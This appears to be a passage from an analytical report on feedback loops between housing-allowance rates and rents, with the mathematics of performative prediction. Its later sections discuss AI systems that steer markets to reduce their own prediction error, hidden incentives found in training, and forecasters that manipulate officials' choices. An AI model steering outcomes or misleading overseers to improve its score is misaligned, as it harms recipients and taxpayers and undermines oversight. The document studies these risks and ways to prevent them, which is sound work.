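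The RealPage evidence is less directly relevant, since a government has no reason to maximise landlords' profits. A public rate gives all landlords the same figure, which might help them settle on similar rents. However, users of RealPage and LRO could see one another's advertised rents, and Calder-Wang and Kim found no clear coordination between them. This is weak evidence that a public figure is not enough to produce coordination, because the test could not rule coordination out.

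Rent-setting software could also speed up landlords' response to a payment rate. BAH rates are public, and the settlement lets RealPage use public information when it recommends rents. There is no evidence that RealPage uses BAH rates, but software that did could change rents on vacant flats near a base as soon as new rates came out, well before the next BAH survey begins in March.

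## The mathematics of a rate that moves its own target

A model with a single number in it, the payment rate, is enough to show what the loop does to an error or to a change in the market. Let p be the rate in dollars a month, and r(p) the rent that officials measure while they are paying p. If each extra dollar on the rate changes the measured rent by φ dollars, the loop gain, then

r(p) = b + φp.

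Everything else that affects rents, such as local wages and the supply of homes, goes into b. Taken literally, b is the measured rent in a town where the programme pays nothing. No study has observed such a town, so the straight line is a reasonable approximation only for modest changes around the present rate.

The simplest rule is to pay whatever rent officials measured the year before:

next year's rate = b + φ × this year's rate.

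The invented town with the $1,550 forecast fits this model. Paying $1,550 instead of $1,500 raised the median rent there from $1,530 to $1,550. Rent rose $20 for a $50 increase in the payment, so φ is 0.4, and b is $1,530 − 0.4 × $1,500 = $930. If the agency starts at $1,500 and pays the previous year's median each time, the rate rises to $1,530, then $1,542, then $1,546.80, and levels off at $1,550.

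The rate stops moving when the measured rent equals it. Call that level p*. Then p* = b + φp*, which gives

p* = b ÷ (1 − φ),

or $930 ÷ 0.6 = $1,550. Each year the gap between the rate and p* becomes φ times what it was: $50, $20, $8, $3.20. The rate therefore converges whenever φ lies between −1 and 1.

If φ were exactly 1 and b above zero, the rate would rise by b every year without end. If φ were above 1, the yearly increases would grow. When φ is negative, a higher rate lowers the measured rent, as it might if it led owners to rent out empty homes. The rate then alternates between values above and below p*, and the swings die out only if φ is above −1.

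Neither the voucher studies nor Boning's work on BAH suggests a loop gain near 1 across a whole market. Even the town's gain of 0.4 is much larger than the evidence supports, but it makes the steps easy to see.

### What the loop adds to a rent increase

Suppose a large employer arrives and raises b by $100. The level at which the rate settles rises by

$100 ÷ (1 − φ) = $100 × (1 + φ + φ² + φ³ + …).

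The first term is the employer's effect. The second is the rent increase that follows when the agency pays the extra $100, the third is the response to that increase, and so on. The factor 1 ÷ (1 − φ) is the multiplier. In the invented town it is 1.67, so the rate would end up $167 higher.

More realistic figures come from the earlier formula for the loop gain, which assumes that officials measure the average rent:

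φ = s × k1 + (1 − s) × k2.

Here s is the programme share, and k1 and k2 are the pass-through to recipients' rents and to everyone else's.

| Programme share (s) | Recipients' rents (k1) | Other rents (k2) | Loop gain (φ) | Final rise in the rate after an outside rise of $100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.009 | $101 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0 | 0.046 | $105 |
| 0.10 | 0.46 | 0.10 | 0.136 | $116 |

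The inputs 0.46 and 0.02 are Collinson and Ganong's voucher estimates, and the 0.46 is probably too high for this purpose. The 0.10 share is an assumption, though it is close to the military's share of rented homes on Oahu. The 0.10 for other rents is invented. No known programme has the combination in the last row. Replacing 0.46 with the same-address estimate of 0.15 changes the three results to $100, $102 and $112.

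In the last row, recipients' rents contribute 4.6 cents to the loop gain. Other tenants' rents contribute 9 cents because they make up 90 per cent of the market, even though the rate affects them less. The two contributions are equal when k2 equals s × k1 ÷ (1 − s), which is about 5 cents per dollar at a programme share of 10 per cent and less than 1 cent at 2 per cent. A study of recipients' rents alone could therefore miss most of the loop. Taking recipients' homes out of the rent data would help only a little. The loop gain would fall from 0.136 to 0.10, and the rate would still end up $111 higher.

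All of these loops converge. In the last row, the first round after the outside increase adds $13.60 of the extra $15.74, and the second adds another $1.85.

The loop gain can differ from place to place. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) derives the same fixed point for a general retrained model, then lets the strength of the feedback vary from case to case. For a payment rate, this gives each place its own multiplier. If outside forces raise rents by $100 in each of two towns, one with the loop gain in the first row of the table and the other with the loop gain in the last, their rates end up about $15 apart.

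Rates can also affect one another, and BAH has up to 14,400 of them. A family priced out of one housing area may rent in the next. Suppose that in each of two neighbouring areas, an extra dollar on the rate raises local rents by 10 cents and rents next door by 5 cents. If rents in both areas rise by $100 for other reasons, both rates end up about $118 higher ($100 ÷ (1 − 0.15)). Someone who had measured only the local effect would expect about $111.

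In the one-number model, two successive changes in the rate are enough to calculate φ. The town's rate rose by $30 and then by $12, so φ is 12 ÷ 30, or 0.4. Hardt proves a general version of this, but also shows that it fails when outside conditions change in the meantime. If the town's rents had risen by another $20 in the second year for unrelated reasons, the same division would give 1.07, wrongly implying that each change in the rate would be larger than the last.

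### Predictions that change what they predict

Economists worried about this problem long before machine learning. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's survey *Performative Prediction* (2023) traces it to Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an influential economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still come true, provided the outcome responds to it without sudden jumps.

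The same argument works for rents. Suppose measured rents always lie between $0 and $5,000. At a rate of $0 the rent cannot be below the rate, and at $5,000 it cannot be above it. If the rent changes without jumps as the rate rises from $0 to $5,000, the two must be equal at some rate in that range. The rent need not change in a straight line, and if it follows a curve, there may be several such rates. The one the agency reaches can then depend on where it starts.

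*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021), the paper that founded the modern field, extended the idea from one published figure to a machine-learning model with many adjustable numbers. Its theory uses five symbols.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the one-number rent model |
|---|---|---|
| θ | The model's adjustable numbers | The rate, p |
| D(θ), the distribution map | The data that appear once model θ is in use | All the rents officials would find while paying p |
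| ε, the sensitivity | The most the data can shift for each unit of change in θ | The size of φ, if all rents move together |
| γ, the strong convexity | How sharply the loss is sure to curve upwards as θ moves away from its best value | 2, for squared error |
| β, the smoothness | The most the slope of the loss can change when θ or the data change by one unit | 2, for squared error |

A model θ is performatively stable if it has the lowest loss of any model on D(θ), the data that its own use produces. Retraining on that data then gives back the same model. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest loss when each candidate is evaluated on the data that its own use would produce, so the data changes with θ during the minimisation instead of being held fixed as it is for the stable model.

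Perdomo and colleagues prove that if ε is less than γ ÷ β, repeated retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most εβ ÷ γ. For squared error, γ ÷ β is 1, so the condition becomes ε < 1, and each round multiplies the distance by φ, as in the one-number model.

The sensitivity, ε, can be larger than the loop gain, φ, because it uses the "earth mover's distance", the smallest average amount by which rents would have to move to turn one set of rents into the other. Suppose an extra dollar on the rate lowers the cheaper half of rents by 10 cents and raises the more expensive half by 10 cents. The average rent does not change, so φ is zero, but ε is 0.10. Eriksen and Ross found a somewhat similar pattern when the number of vouchers rose. The theorem allows for such shifts because a detailed model might respond to them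 even if the average rent stays the same.

Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if the loss is not strongly convex, if it is not smooth, or if ε is too large. Housing rates based on a median or a 40th percentile suit absolute-gap losses, which have a kink and are neither smooth nor strongly convex. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for these rates, though the one-number model still applies if r(p) is the measured percentile and φ is the response of that percentile.

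If rents jump suddenly at a particular rate, there may be no stable rate. In a rescaled version of one of the paper's examples, the measured rent is $1,400 if the rate is at least $1,500, and $1,600 if it is lower. An agency that sets its rate to last year's measured rent will alternate between $1,400 and $1,600 forever. The optimal rate is $1,500, which misses the measured rent by $100, but retraining would not keep the rate there. Landlords are unlikely to respond this neatly, but a rule that changes at a threshold could produce a smaller jump.

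### Accurate predictions of inflated rents

Suppose individual rents scatter around b + φp, and the rate does not affect how widely they scatter. Write σ² for the variance, the average squared distance of rents from their mean. The average squared error of a rate p, on the rents that p itself produces, is then

(b + φp − p)² + σ².

The agency cannot change σ², so it does best by making the first term zero, which happens at the stable rate, p = b ÷ (1 − φ). In this case, retraining leads to the most accurate possible rate, and its average error is zero no matter how strong the loop is.

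In the invented town, an agency that held the rate at $1,500 would have recorded an error of $30. The frozen rate is less accurate, but rents are $20 lower under it. Neither stability nor optimality involves a comparison with the counterfactual rent.

Data collected at the stable rate do not reveal the loop either. A second town with no feedback and a b of $1,550 would have the same rate, median and error of zero. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers because the data these models generate never contradict them.

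The stable and optimal rates differ once the rate affects something besides the average. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) gives an example in which the outcome always has mean μ, but its standard deviation is ε times the prediction. The stable prediction is μ, but the optimal one is lower, at μ ÷ (1 + ε²), because a lower prediction makes outcomes less spread out and so easier to predict.

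The same thing can happen with the loop included. Suppose that in the invented town the standard deviation of rents is a fifth of the rate. The stable rate is still $1,550, with a standard deviation of $310 and an average squared error of 310², or 96,100. At a rate of $1,395, the average rent is $1,488, so the rate is $93 too low on average. But the standard deviation falls to $279, and the average squared error reaches its minimum of 93² + 279², or 86,490. Someone setting the rate to minimize this error would therefore knowingly underpay, because the narrower spread of rents reduces the error by more than the $93 gap adds to it.

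The gain can also lie in the other direction. Perdomo and colleagues describe a biased coin whose chance of heads rises slightly with the predicted chance. In one numerical example, the stable model predicts a 72.2 per cent chance of heads, which matches the true chance. The optimal model predicts 75 per cent, which makes the true chance 72.5 per cent. Its prediction is slightly too high, but its expected error is lower because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

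In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, the average outcome always equals the prediction, so every model is stable. The closest equivalent in housing is a privatised home on a military base, where the rent typically equals the tenant's allowance. If officials measured only such homes, b would be 0 and φ would be 1, and any rate they chose would look correct.

Their most extreme case depends on dropping a term from the loss. Half the squared error, (y − p)² ÷ 2, where y is the outcome and p is the prediction, expands to y²÷2 − yp + p²÷2. On a fixed set of data, y²÷2 is the same for every model, so dropping it doesn't change which model fits best. Now suppose the outcome is always 0.6 times the prediction. With or without that term, each round of retraining multiplies the prediction by 0.6, so it approaches zero. Zero is the best possible prediction under the full loss, which equals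 0.08p², but the worst under the shortened loss, which equals −0.1p². A simplification that is harmless in ordinary machine learning can therefore reverse the ranking of models once they affect the data.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that the distance between a stable and an optimal model is at most 2Lε ÷ γ, where L is the most the loss can change when an outcome changes by one unit. If no prediction is wrong by more than $1,000, then L is 2,000 for squared error, and the limit is $2,000 × ε. With an ε of 0.009, the stable and optimal rates are within about $18 of each other. With an ε of 0.136, the limit is $272, which is too loose to give much assurance that the two rates are close.

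### Slow leases and moving markets

So far we have assumed that rents respond fully to the new rate within a year. Real rents adjust more slowly, because many tenants are in the middle of a lease and landlords often leave a sitting tenant's rent unchanged. *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) lets new data depend on the previous data as well as on the model. In one of its examples, a fixed fraction of the data responds to the current model each round and the rest stays as it was.

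Suppose landlords reset 30 per cent of rents each year, the long-run loop gain is 0.136, and the agency mistakenly overpays by $100 for one year. If all rents adjusted at once, the measured rent would be $13.60 too high that year, $1.85 the next and 25 cents the year after. With only 30 per cent resetting each year, it is $4.08 too high in the first year, then $3.02, then $2.24, and still more than $1 too high in the fifth. The excess totals $15.74 over all years in both cases, but slow leases spread it over a longer period, so a small first-year effect is weak evidence that the loop gain is small. A study that stopped after one year would estimate the loop gain at 0.04.

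Brown and colleagues prove that retraining converges if ε × (1 + β ÷ γ) is less than 1, where ε now limits the influence of both the old data and the model. For squared error, ε has to be below one half instead of 1. The limit is lower because the new rate is a copy of the old data, so last year's rents affect this year's twice, once directly and once through the rate.

This condition can be stricter than necessary. In the slow-lease example, 70 per cent of last year's rent level carries over, so ε is at least 0.7 and the theorem gives no guarantee, even though the error shrinks by about 26 per cent a year. The theorem uses a single number for two influences, and in this example one is large and the other tiny. Brown and colleagues also acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that its population follows a fixed rule of this kind, let alone how sensitive that rule is. They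 suggest reading their guarantees as conditional statements.

Averaging several years of data also adds memory, but to the model instead of the market. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) shows that training on a combination of past data can improve convergence. In the one-number model, whether it helps depends on the sign of φ. Averaging the last two years' rents damps the swings of a rate that overshoots, even if φ is −1. When φ is 0.136, averaging slows convergence, and each round eventually leaves about 30 per cent of the previous error instead of 14 per cent.

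Market rents also change for reasons unrelated to the payment rate. In *Partially Performative Prediction*, Lee and Zrnic (2026) split the data into a part that responds to the model and a part that changes independently of it. If only recipients' rents respond, the responsive part is the programme share, and for squared error the theorem's shrinking factor becomes s × k1. A large unresponsive part therefore weakens the loop, but changes in it can also move the stable rate every year. Their upper limit on the extra error from retraining grows with the total distance the stable model moves.

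For example, if b rises by $60 every year and φ is 0.136, the rate eventually rises by $60 ÷ (1 − 0.136), or about $69, a year. Because the rate equals last year's measured rent, it is also about $69 below this year's. Tenants and officials would correctly see that the rate never catches up with the market, but about $9 of each year's increase would come from the loop, so the payment would be pushing rents up even while lagging behind them.

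### Guarantees for strong loops

Some newer results don't require the model to have only a weak influence on the data. One approach, from Hardt, is to add a penalty equal to δ times the squared prediction to what the model minimises. Hardt shows that retraining then converges as long as φ is between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough δ can make any loop converge. However, the penalty also pulls every prediction towards zero. With a δ of 0.1, the invented town's rate would settle at about $1,329 while the median rent was $1,461.

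That may not matter for a video website, which only needs to put the best videos first, but a housing programme has to get the dollar amount right. Hardt shows how to convert the penalised answer back into the stable rate of the original problem. If φ is below 1, the conversion brings the town's rate back to $1,550, so the penalty has not removed the loop's effect on rents.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, make no assumption about how people respond. They start from "no-regret" algorithms. Over enough rounds, the average loss of such an algorithm is no higher than that of the best single model in hindsight, even if an opponent chooses the data. Retraining on all the data collected so far, not just the latest round, has this property for losses such as squared error in the one-number model.

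Farina and Perdomo prove that if the institution then picks at random among the models the algorithm has produced, this mixture is approximately stable, meaning that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data the mixture generates. The result requires a bounded loss and a deterministic algorithm, so that the randomness comes only from the data and the final draw. The mixture also avoids the need to find a single stable model. When ε is above γ ÷ β, finding one can be intractable in problems with many adjustable numbers, and in some problems none exists.

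In the town whose rent jumps between $1,400 and $1,600, the agency could pay the average of all past measured rents instead of the latest one. The rate would then go to $1,400, $1,500, $1,467, $1,500, $1,480, and so on, approaching $1,500. The measured rent would still jump every year, so the rate would be wrong by about $100 each time. The mixture is nevertheless stable, because no other fixed rate would do better.

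The guarantee also needs many rounds. For retraining on all past data, the shortfall from perfect stability is at most

G² ÷ (2γ) × (ln T + 1) ÷ T,

where T is the number of rounds and G is the steepest slope the loss can have. If rates and measured rents always stay between $1,400 and $1,600, then G is 400 and γ is 2. After ten annual rates, the mixture's average squared error could still exceed that of the best fixed rate by about 13,200, which is the square of $115. After a hundred years the figure would be the square of $47. These are worst cases, and a weak loop would settle much sooner, but a weak loop does not need the theorem.

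Farina and Perdomo extend the result to data that depend on the whole history of models, again without assumptions about the form of that dependence, so it covers leases that adjust slowly and markets that drift. They prove that no fixed model would have had a noticeably lower average loss on the same sequence of data. This comparison doesn't account for the different rents that another fixed rate would have produced.

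They suggest that their work helps explain why common training methods do not produce runaway feedback loops. This is limited reassurance for a payment rate, because the theory confines the model to a limited range, and a rate that has risen to the top of its range can count as stable. Suppose the law caps the rate at $2,000 and the measured rent at that rate is $2,500. The cap is the closest prediction the agency is allowed to make, so retraining returns $2,000 every year. The cap would keep the rate from rising even if the loop were still pushing up rents. LHA has a national maximum of this kind.

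A follow-up by the same two researchers, *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026), finds stable mixtures while deploying few models. The result holds for convex losses and any response, including one with jumps. Deploying few models would suit a rate that changes only once a year. But the agency would still have to choose its payment formula at random, so two identical families could receive different amounts because they applied in different years.

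## Choosing what the model should aim at

Even if a model predicts rents perfectly, the government can still pay too much, because the payment itself may have raised those rents. Officials therefore have to decide which figure the model should produce, and the law behind the BAH study describes two.

### Two requirements in one law

In the text AGORA reproduces, section 624 requires any proposed rate to be one that "accurately reflects housing prices" in the area and is "sufficient" for military families there to obtain adequate and affordable housing.

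The typical rent and the amount a family needs to find adequate housing can differ. Suppose the median three-bedroom townhouse near one base rents for $2,000, but families can reliably find an adequate one for $1,700. A rate of $1,700 is sufficient but well below the typical price. Near another base the median is also $2,000, but so few homes come up in summer that newly arrived families have to pay $2,300. A rate of $2,000 is accurate there but insufficient.

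The two requirements also treat errors differently. For accuracy, paying $100 too much is as bad as paying $100 too little. Sufficiency only sets a minimum, so $10,000 a month would satisfy it almost anywhere. If officials wanted the rate to be enough for nine families in ten, they could train the model on what each family had to pay for an adequate home, and make each dollar of underestimate count nine times as much as a dollar of overestimate. But they would have to choose the nine-in-ten target themselves, because Section 624 gives no such figure. It also does not define "adequate" or "affordable", or rank the two requirements.

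It does require the department to tell members what type of rental housing their rate is meant to support in each place, which would put at least part of the standard in writing.

### Whether BAH is already sufficient

CNA's two recent studies seem to have opposite results. In the Department of Defense review, CNA compared service members with civilians who had similar incomes left after paying for housing. For nearly every group of service members, the average allowance exceeded those civilians' housing costs. The margin was largest for E-2s with dependents, who are near the bottom of the enlisted ranks.

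*An Evaluation of Basic Allowance for Housing (BAH) Adequacy Standards* (Pikulin, Cheng and Rosenquist, 2026) found that nearly half of recipients overspend, even after allowing for the share of housing costs they are expected to pay themselves.

Both findings can be true, because service members choose different homes from comparable civilians. Their homes tend to have more bedrooms and are more likely to be detached houses. Among those living off base, 48 per cent have bought a home, although the allowance is based on rents. More than half of those who overspend live in a home above the standard for their rank.

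The best evidence on whether the rates are sufficient comes from members who rent a home within their standard. Of these, 24 per cent overspend by 5 per cent or more. This shows that a rate can be generous on average and still leave many people short, but it doesn't prove the rates are wrong, since half of standard homes cost more than a rate based on the median. The figures are self-reported, and only about a quarter of invited members responded, though the researchers weighted the answers to represent all recipients.

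Recipients' opinions of the allowance would be a poor training target. Among those who said BAH did not cover their monthly expenses, 46 per cent reported costs at or below their allowance. Pikulin and colleagues suggest that some may expect it to pay for things it was not meant to cover, such as maintenance or pet rent.

Training the model on what recipients spend would create a new loop. In the earlier Oahu example, members used $60 of a $200 increase to get better housing. If the next rate followed their spending, the loop gain would be 0.3 even if no landlord raised the rent.

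### Four possible targets

Consider another invented town, with a loop gain of 0.2. The agency pays $1,500 this year and the median rent is also $1,500. Next year a new employer will add $60 to rents whatever the agency does, so

next year's median rent = $1,260 + 0.2 × next year's rate.

The table shows the rate that each target would produce. The last figure is an assumption, because it depends on what officials consider adequate.

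| Target | Rate next year | Data needed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current rent | $1,500 | Recent rents of suitable homes | Out of date when paid |
| Next year's rent | $1,575 | Recent rents and a forecast of growth | Includes rent increases caused by the rate |
| Counterfactual rent, with the rate held at $1,500 | $1,560 | The same, plus an estimate of how rents respond to the rate | Nobody can observe it directly once the rate changes |
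| Lowest payment that secures adequate housing | Perhaps $1,450 | A housing standard, vacancies, and what families found and paid | Depends on a judgement about adequacy |

A model trained on current rent scores well if it matches the latest survey, even though rents may have changed by the time the rate is paid. This delay may not matter much when rents grow steadily. CNA points out that with growth of 2 per cent a year, members who move in summer get a rate about 2 per cent too low, which is small compared with other differences between homes. If rents jump by 10 or 12 per cent, new arrivals face large costs or have to accept worse housing. The delay also postpones the feedback between rates and rents without removing it, because this year's rents already include landlords' responses to earlier rates.

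CNA considered adding expected inflation to BAH, which would in effect make next year's rent the target. This would work only if someone could forecast rents reasonably well. Zillow and Redfin advertise a median error of about 2 per cent for homes on the market, but they estimate a home's current value, often when its asking price is already known. CNA did not know how well such tools would forecast local rents a year or more ahead.

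Even a perfect forecaster would have to account for the effect of its own forecast on market prices. In the invented town, $1,575 is the only rate that matches the market price once the agency pays it, and $15 of that price results from the agency paying more than $1,500.

The counterfactual target leaves out this $15, but it depends on the reference rate. Holding the rate at $1,400 instead of $1,500 would lower the target from $1,560 to $1,540, so choosing the reference rate is partly deciding how much to pay.

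Updating the reference every year would remove each year's new feedback but keep all the feedback from previous years. Suppose the agency always asks what rents would be if it kept paying last year's rate. After the employer arrives, the target is $1,560, then $1,572, then $1,574.40, and it gradually approaches $1,575.

A counterfactual target can also exclude increases that pay for something useful. If tenants have more to spend, one landlord may install better heating and charge for it, while another just charges more. Podimata (2025) explains in *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* that research on how people respond to algorithms separates "gaming" from genuine improvement. Her survey covers people who change the information a model uses about them, but not people who change the outcome the model is trained to predict, as a landlord does by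 raising the rent. The methods it describes therefore can't simply be applied here.

Aiming for the lowest adequate payment is closest to what "sufficient" means and gives the government a reason not to overpay, but it requires data that the department may not have. CNA originally planned to judge BAH by whether members moved on or off base when rates changed, but could not get occupancy records for the Army's or Air Force's privatised housing.

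This target could produce rates that are much too low if the data is incomplete. Suppose the agency pays a family $1,300 and the family adds $200 of its own to rent an adequate home. A model that has no record of the extra $200 will treat $1,300 as enough. It could make a similar mistake if one adequate flat is available at $1,300 but 50 families need homes.

### Whether a model should judge adequacy

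CNA argues that machine learning should not decide what counts as adequate housing, because an AI's designers may build in objectives that others cannot see, and because an AI may have learned about the world from the internet. The second reason hardly applies to a model trained only on rents.

A better reason is that there is no correct answer to train on. A model can learn from rental data what a three-bedroom townhouse costs, but not whether a sergeant with two children should have three bedrooms. It could learn to copy officials' past decisions, but that would repeat their judgement rather than replace it.

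Machine learning can still help once officials have set the standard. CNA suggests a hedonic model, which estimates the price of a home from features such as its size, type and location. In a town where demand for waterfront holiday homes pushes up the general rent index, such a model could estimate the cost of an adequate home away from the water. Officials could also estimate how many families would find a suitable home within a month at each possible rate.

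The division is imperfect because someone still has to decide which neighbourhoods are suitable and which civilians are comparable, and a programmer may end up making those choices while preparing the data. Combining accuracy and sufficiency in a single objective would make this worse, because the weight on each would be a policy decision that few people outside the project would notice. It would be safer for officials to publish the standard, use the model to price it, and report separately how many families found a home that met the standard for that amount.

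### Three ways to use the model

The system's behavior depends on how the agency trains it as well as on the target. The agency could fit a model once, retrain it every year, or use a system that chooses rates to minimize its own future errors.

A model fitted once does not learn from the effects of its own rates, but the loop continues if the model uses the latest rents as an input. For example, a fixed formula that pays last year's median rent plus 3 per cent still passes on anything landlords added last year.

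Retraining a model every year fits it to the latest rents, taking them as given. Before the employer arrived, such retraining would have led to the invented town's stable rate of $1,500, where the rate equals the average rent (assuming the average and the median are the same). That rate includes the effect of the loop, but training does not select rates for their effect on the market.

A system that minimises future error can gain by changing the market. Suppose that as the rate rises, more landlords set their rents close to it, so rents become less spread out and easier to predict. Each extra dollar on the rate reduces the variance of rents by c. This is an illustrative assumption, and no study has measured such an effect for a housing payment. The average squared error is then

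(b + φp − p)² + σ² − cp,

where σ² − cp is the variance when the rate is p. At the stable rate the first term is zero, and a small increase in the rate barely changes it. The variance falls straight away, so the system can reduce its error by paying more. The error is smallest at

p = b ÷ (1 − φ) + c ÷ (2(1 − φ)²).

The first part is the stable rate and the second is the overpayment. If c is 40 and φ is 0.2, the overpayment is 40 ÷ 1.28, or about $31. The town would pay $1,531, and the average rent would rise to only $1,506. This $25 gap adds 625 to the squared error, but the variance falls by 1,250.

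If the standard deviation of rents was initially $200, the typical error falls only to $198.40. The agency gets this tiny gain in accuracy by paying each recipient $31 more a month, or about $375,000 a year for a thousand recipients.

The effect does not depend on landlords raising rents on average. With φ at zero, the system would still overpay by $20, so finding no loop gain would not rule out steering. If a higher rate spread rents out more, as in the earlier example with the $1,395 rate, the system would underpay instead.

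People can steer the market for the same reason. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a review of this research, notes that firms whose predictions have enough influence can push people towards outcomes that earn the firm more. The review is about firms in general, but a contractor with a bonus for accurate housing rates would be in that position.

### Steering by accident

An agency that retrains its model might unknowingly select for versions that steer market prices. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike built simple tests for this problem in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (2020). They call an incentive "hidden" when a behaviour would improve a model's results but training does not lead the model to adopt it.

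In the test most like the rent example, a model has to guess two random numbers. Both average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if it guesses above 0.5 for one of them, the other number will be zero in the next round. Guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the squared error on one number and removes all the error on the other.

Models trained the ordinary way passed the test, with guesses that stayed near zero. Krueger and colleagues then kept the same measure of error but trained many models side by side, regularly replacing the worst-performing fifth with copies of the best. These models often made the skewed guess, especially when there were many of them and the replacements were frequent.

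A housing department could easily do something similar by trying several models in different areas, paying the rates they produce, and adopting the model with the smallest errors. In the example above, the department would choose the model that overpaid by $31.

Avoiding this kind of selection is not always enough. In another test, Krueger and colleagues had a model choose between cooperating and defecting. Cooperating lowered its reward in the current round but raised it in the next. They used a simple learning method set to consider only the current round, so the model should have learned to defect, but in three of five runs it mostly cooperated. Its actions rarely changed from one round to the next, so the method attributed the benefits of the previous action to the current one. Housing rates also change slowly, which could make last year's effects hard to separate from this year's.

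Krueger and colleagues tried to remedy this by repeatedly moving models between copies of the environment, so that a different model benefited from each one's earlier behaviour. This nearly eliminated the problem in the simple tests, although with ten models and a replacement after every step, they still cooperated as much as 20 per cent of the time. The method did not work well in a simulated news recommender.

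The agency could move each model to a new housing area every year. That would help if overpaying made rents easier to predict only after the model had moved. In the steering example, though, the higher rate affects the same year's rents, so they would become easier to predict before the model moved. The method also assumes that the environments do not affect one another, but families from one housing area can rent in another.

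### Judging a rate by rents it did not affect

Another approach is to ignore any improvement that comes from changing the market. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes this for parts of the world it calls "delicate", where it is hard to specify the right outcome and deliberate influence could easily do harm. The market price of an asset is one of its examples.

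Their method starts with a diagram of what affects what. The designer marks the delicate part, works out how it would develop under some default action, and scores every other action as if the delicate part had developed that way. For housing, the agency would score every candidate rate using the rents it would expect at a reference rate. With a reference of $1,500, the scoring would use the same average and spread of rents in the invented town for every candidate. A rate of $1,531 would no longer get credit for narrowing the spread, and $1,500 would score best.

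Farquhar and colleagues tested the idea in a simulated recommender system in which users grew more interested in whatever it showed them. Treating users' preferences as delicate slowed this change without meaningfully reducing accuracy, but did not stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. Similarly, a housing agency that gave its model no credit for raising rents could still raise them by paying more.

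The method also needs a correct diagram and a good estimate of what would have happened. Experiments alone cannot provide that estimate for effects that build up over several steps, so the agency would need a simulation or further assumptions. For example, an estimate of how rents would develop over five years at the reference rate would partly depend on the agency's own model of the market.

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) describes a way to get an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, to predict what would happen without the influence of its answer. A random mechanism occasionally hides the answer from everyone, and an automatic system later scores the hidden answer against what happened. The oracle gets no score when people see its answer, so it does best by predicting what would happen if nobody saw it.

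They trained such an oracle to predict the profits of 26 invented companies. A company might make a profit of 6 if the prediction stayed hidden. If the prediction was published, the profit was 70 per cent of that figure plus 60 per cent of the prediction, so publishing a prediction of 6 produced a profit of 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. The oracle's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for published ones. For this company, a published prediction would have had to be 10.5 to be correct.

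A housing agency could calculate a new rate everywhere but pay only the reference rate in a few randomly chosen areas, then train the model on rents from those areas alone. With 300 housing areas and a 5 per cent chance of each being chosen, it would get about 15 unaffected areas a year. Some recipients would get less than the new rate because their area happened to be chosen. Recipients elsewhere would get a rate based on what rents would have been without the new rate, which would be slightly below what landlords actually charged them.

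Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against hiding one oracle's answer and then asking another the same question, because the first oracle's prediction may account for the second's influence. The housing equivalent is using the reference rate in one area and the new rate in the neighbouring area. Rents could still rise on both sides of the boundary.

*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses a diagram to show why the oracle design works. The real outcome has no effect on the oracle's score, so the oracle cannot raise its score by influencing that outcome. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which predictions are hidden only inside the model's simulated world. For housing, this would mean that nobody has to receive a different rate just to provide data, but the results would be only as good as the simulation.

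### Changing how forecasts are scored

A proper scoring rule scores forecasts so that forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe. Squared error has this property if the forecast cannot affect the outcome. In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show that this property generally fails when the forecast can affect the outcome. They count a forecast as honest if it matches what the forecaster expects to happen once people have seen it.

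In one example, a newspaper's AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money based on the forecast. Forecasts of 10, 60 and 90 per cent would each match the true probability of a run once published, so accuracy alone cannot determine which to publish. Often the forecast with the best expected score would not match the true probabilities. In 948 simulated cases with five possible outcomes, the best-scoring forecast differed from the true probabilities by about 0.10 on average, measured as straight-line distance.

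For questions with two possible answers, Oesterheld and colleagues show that changing the scoring rule can make this error arbitrarily small, provided the forecast's influence has a known limit. These rules are impractical because they reward accuracy enormously more at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no rule can guarantee an arbitrarily small error. The method might therefore work for a yes-or-no forecast of whether the median rent will exceed $1,600, but not for a forecast of how rents will be spread over ten price bands.

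They find that repeated retraining avoids the problem under suitable conditions, because each round treats the latest outcomes as fixed. This is a good reason to prefer a model retrained every year to a system that minimises future error. The retrained model's rate would be honest in their sense, but it would include whatever landlords had added to rents in response to it.

Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found that proper scoring rules can reward manipulation, and built a simple class of rules that avoids it in a model with audits. More recently, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, suggest making a separate forecast for each action people might take next. A housing model could forecast a median rent of $1,500 if the agency pays $1,500, and $1,520 if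 it pays $1,600. As long as landlords respond to the payment and not to the forecast, each forecast has a fixed right answer. Officials could also read the loop gain directly from the two forecasts, since raising the payment by $100 raises the median rent by $20.

But a forecaster could still manipulate the choice of payment rate. If rents were easier to predict at a rate of $1,600, the forecaster might make the $1,500 option look worse than it was. Officials would then choose $1,600, and nobody would find out that the $1,500 forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues prove that ordinary scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of manipulation in general.

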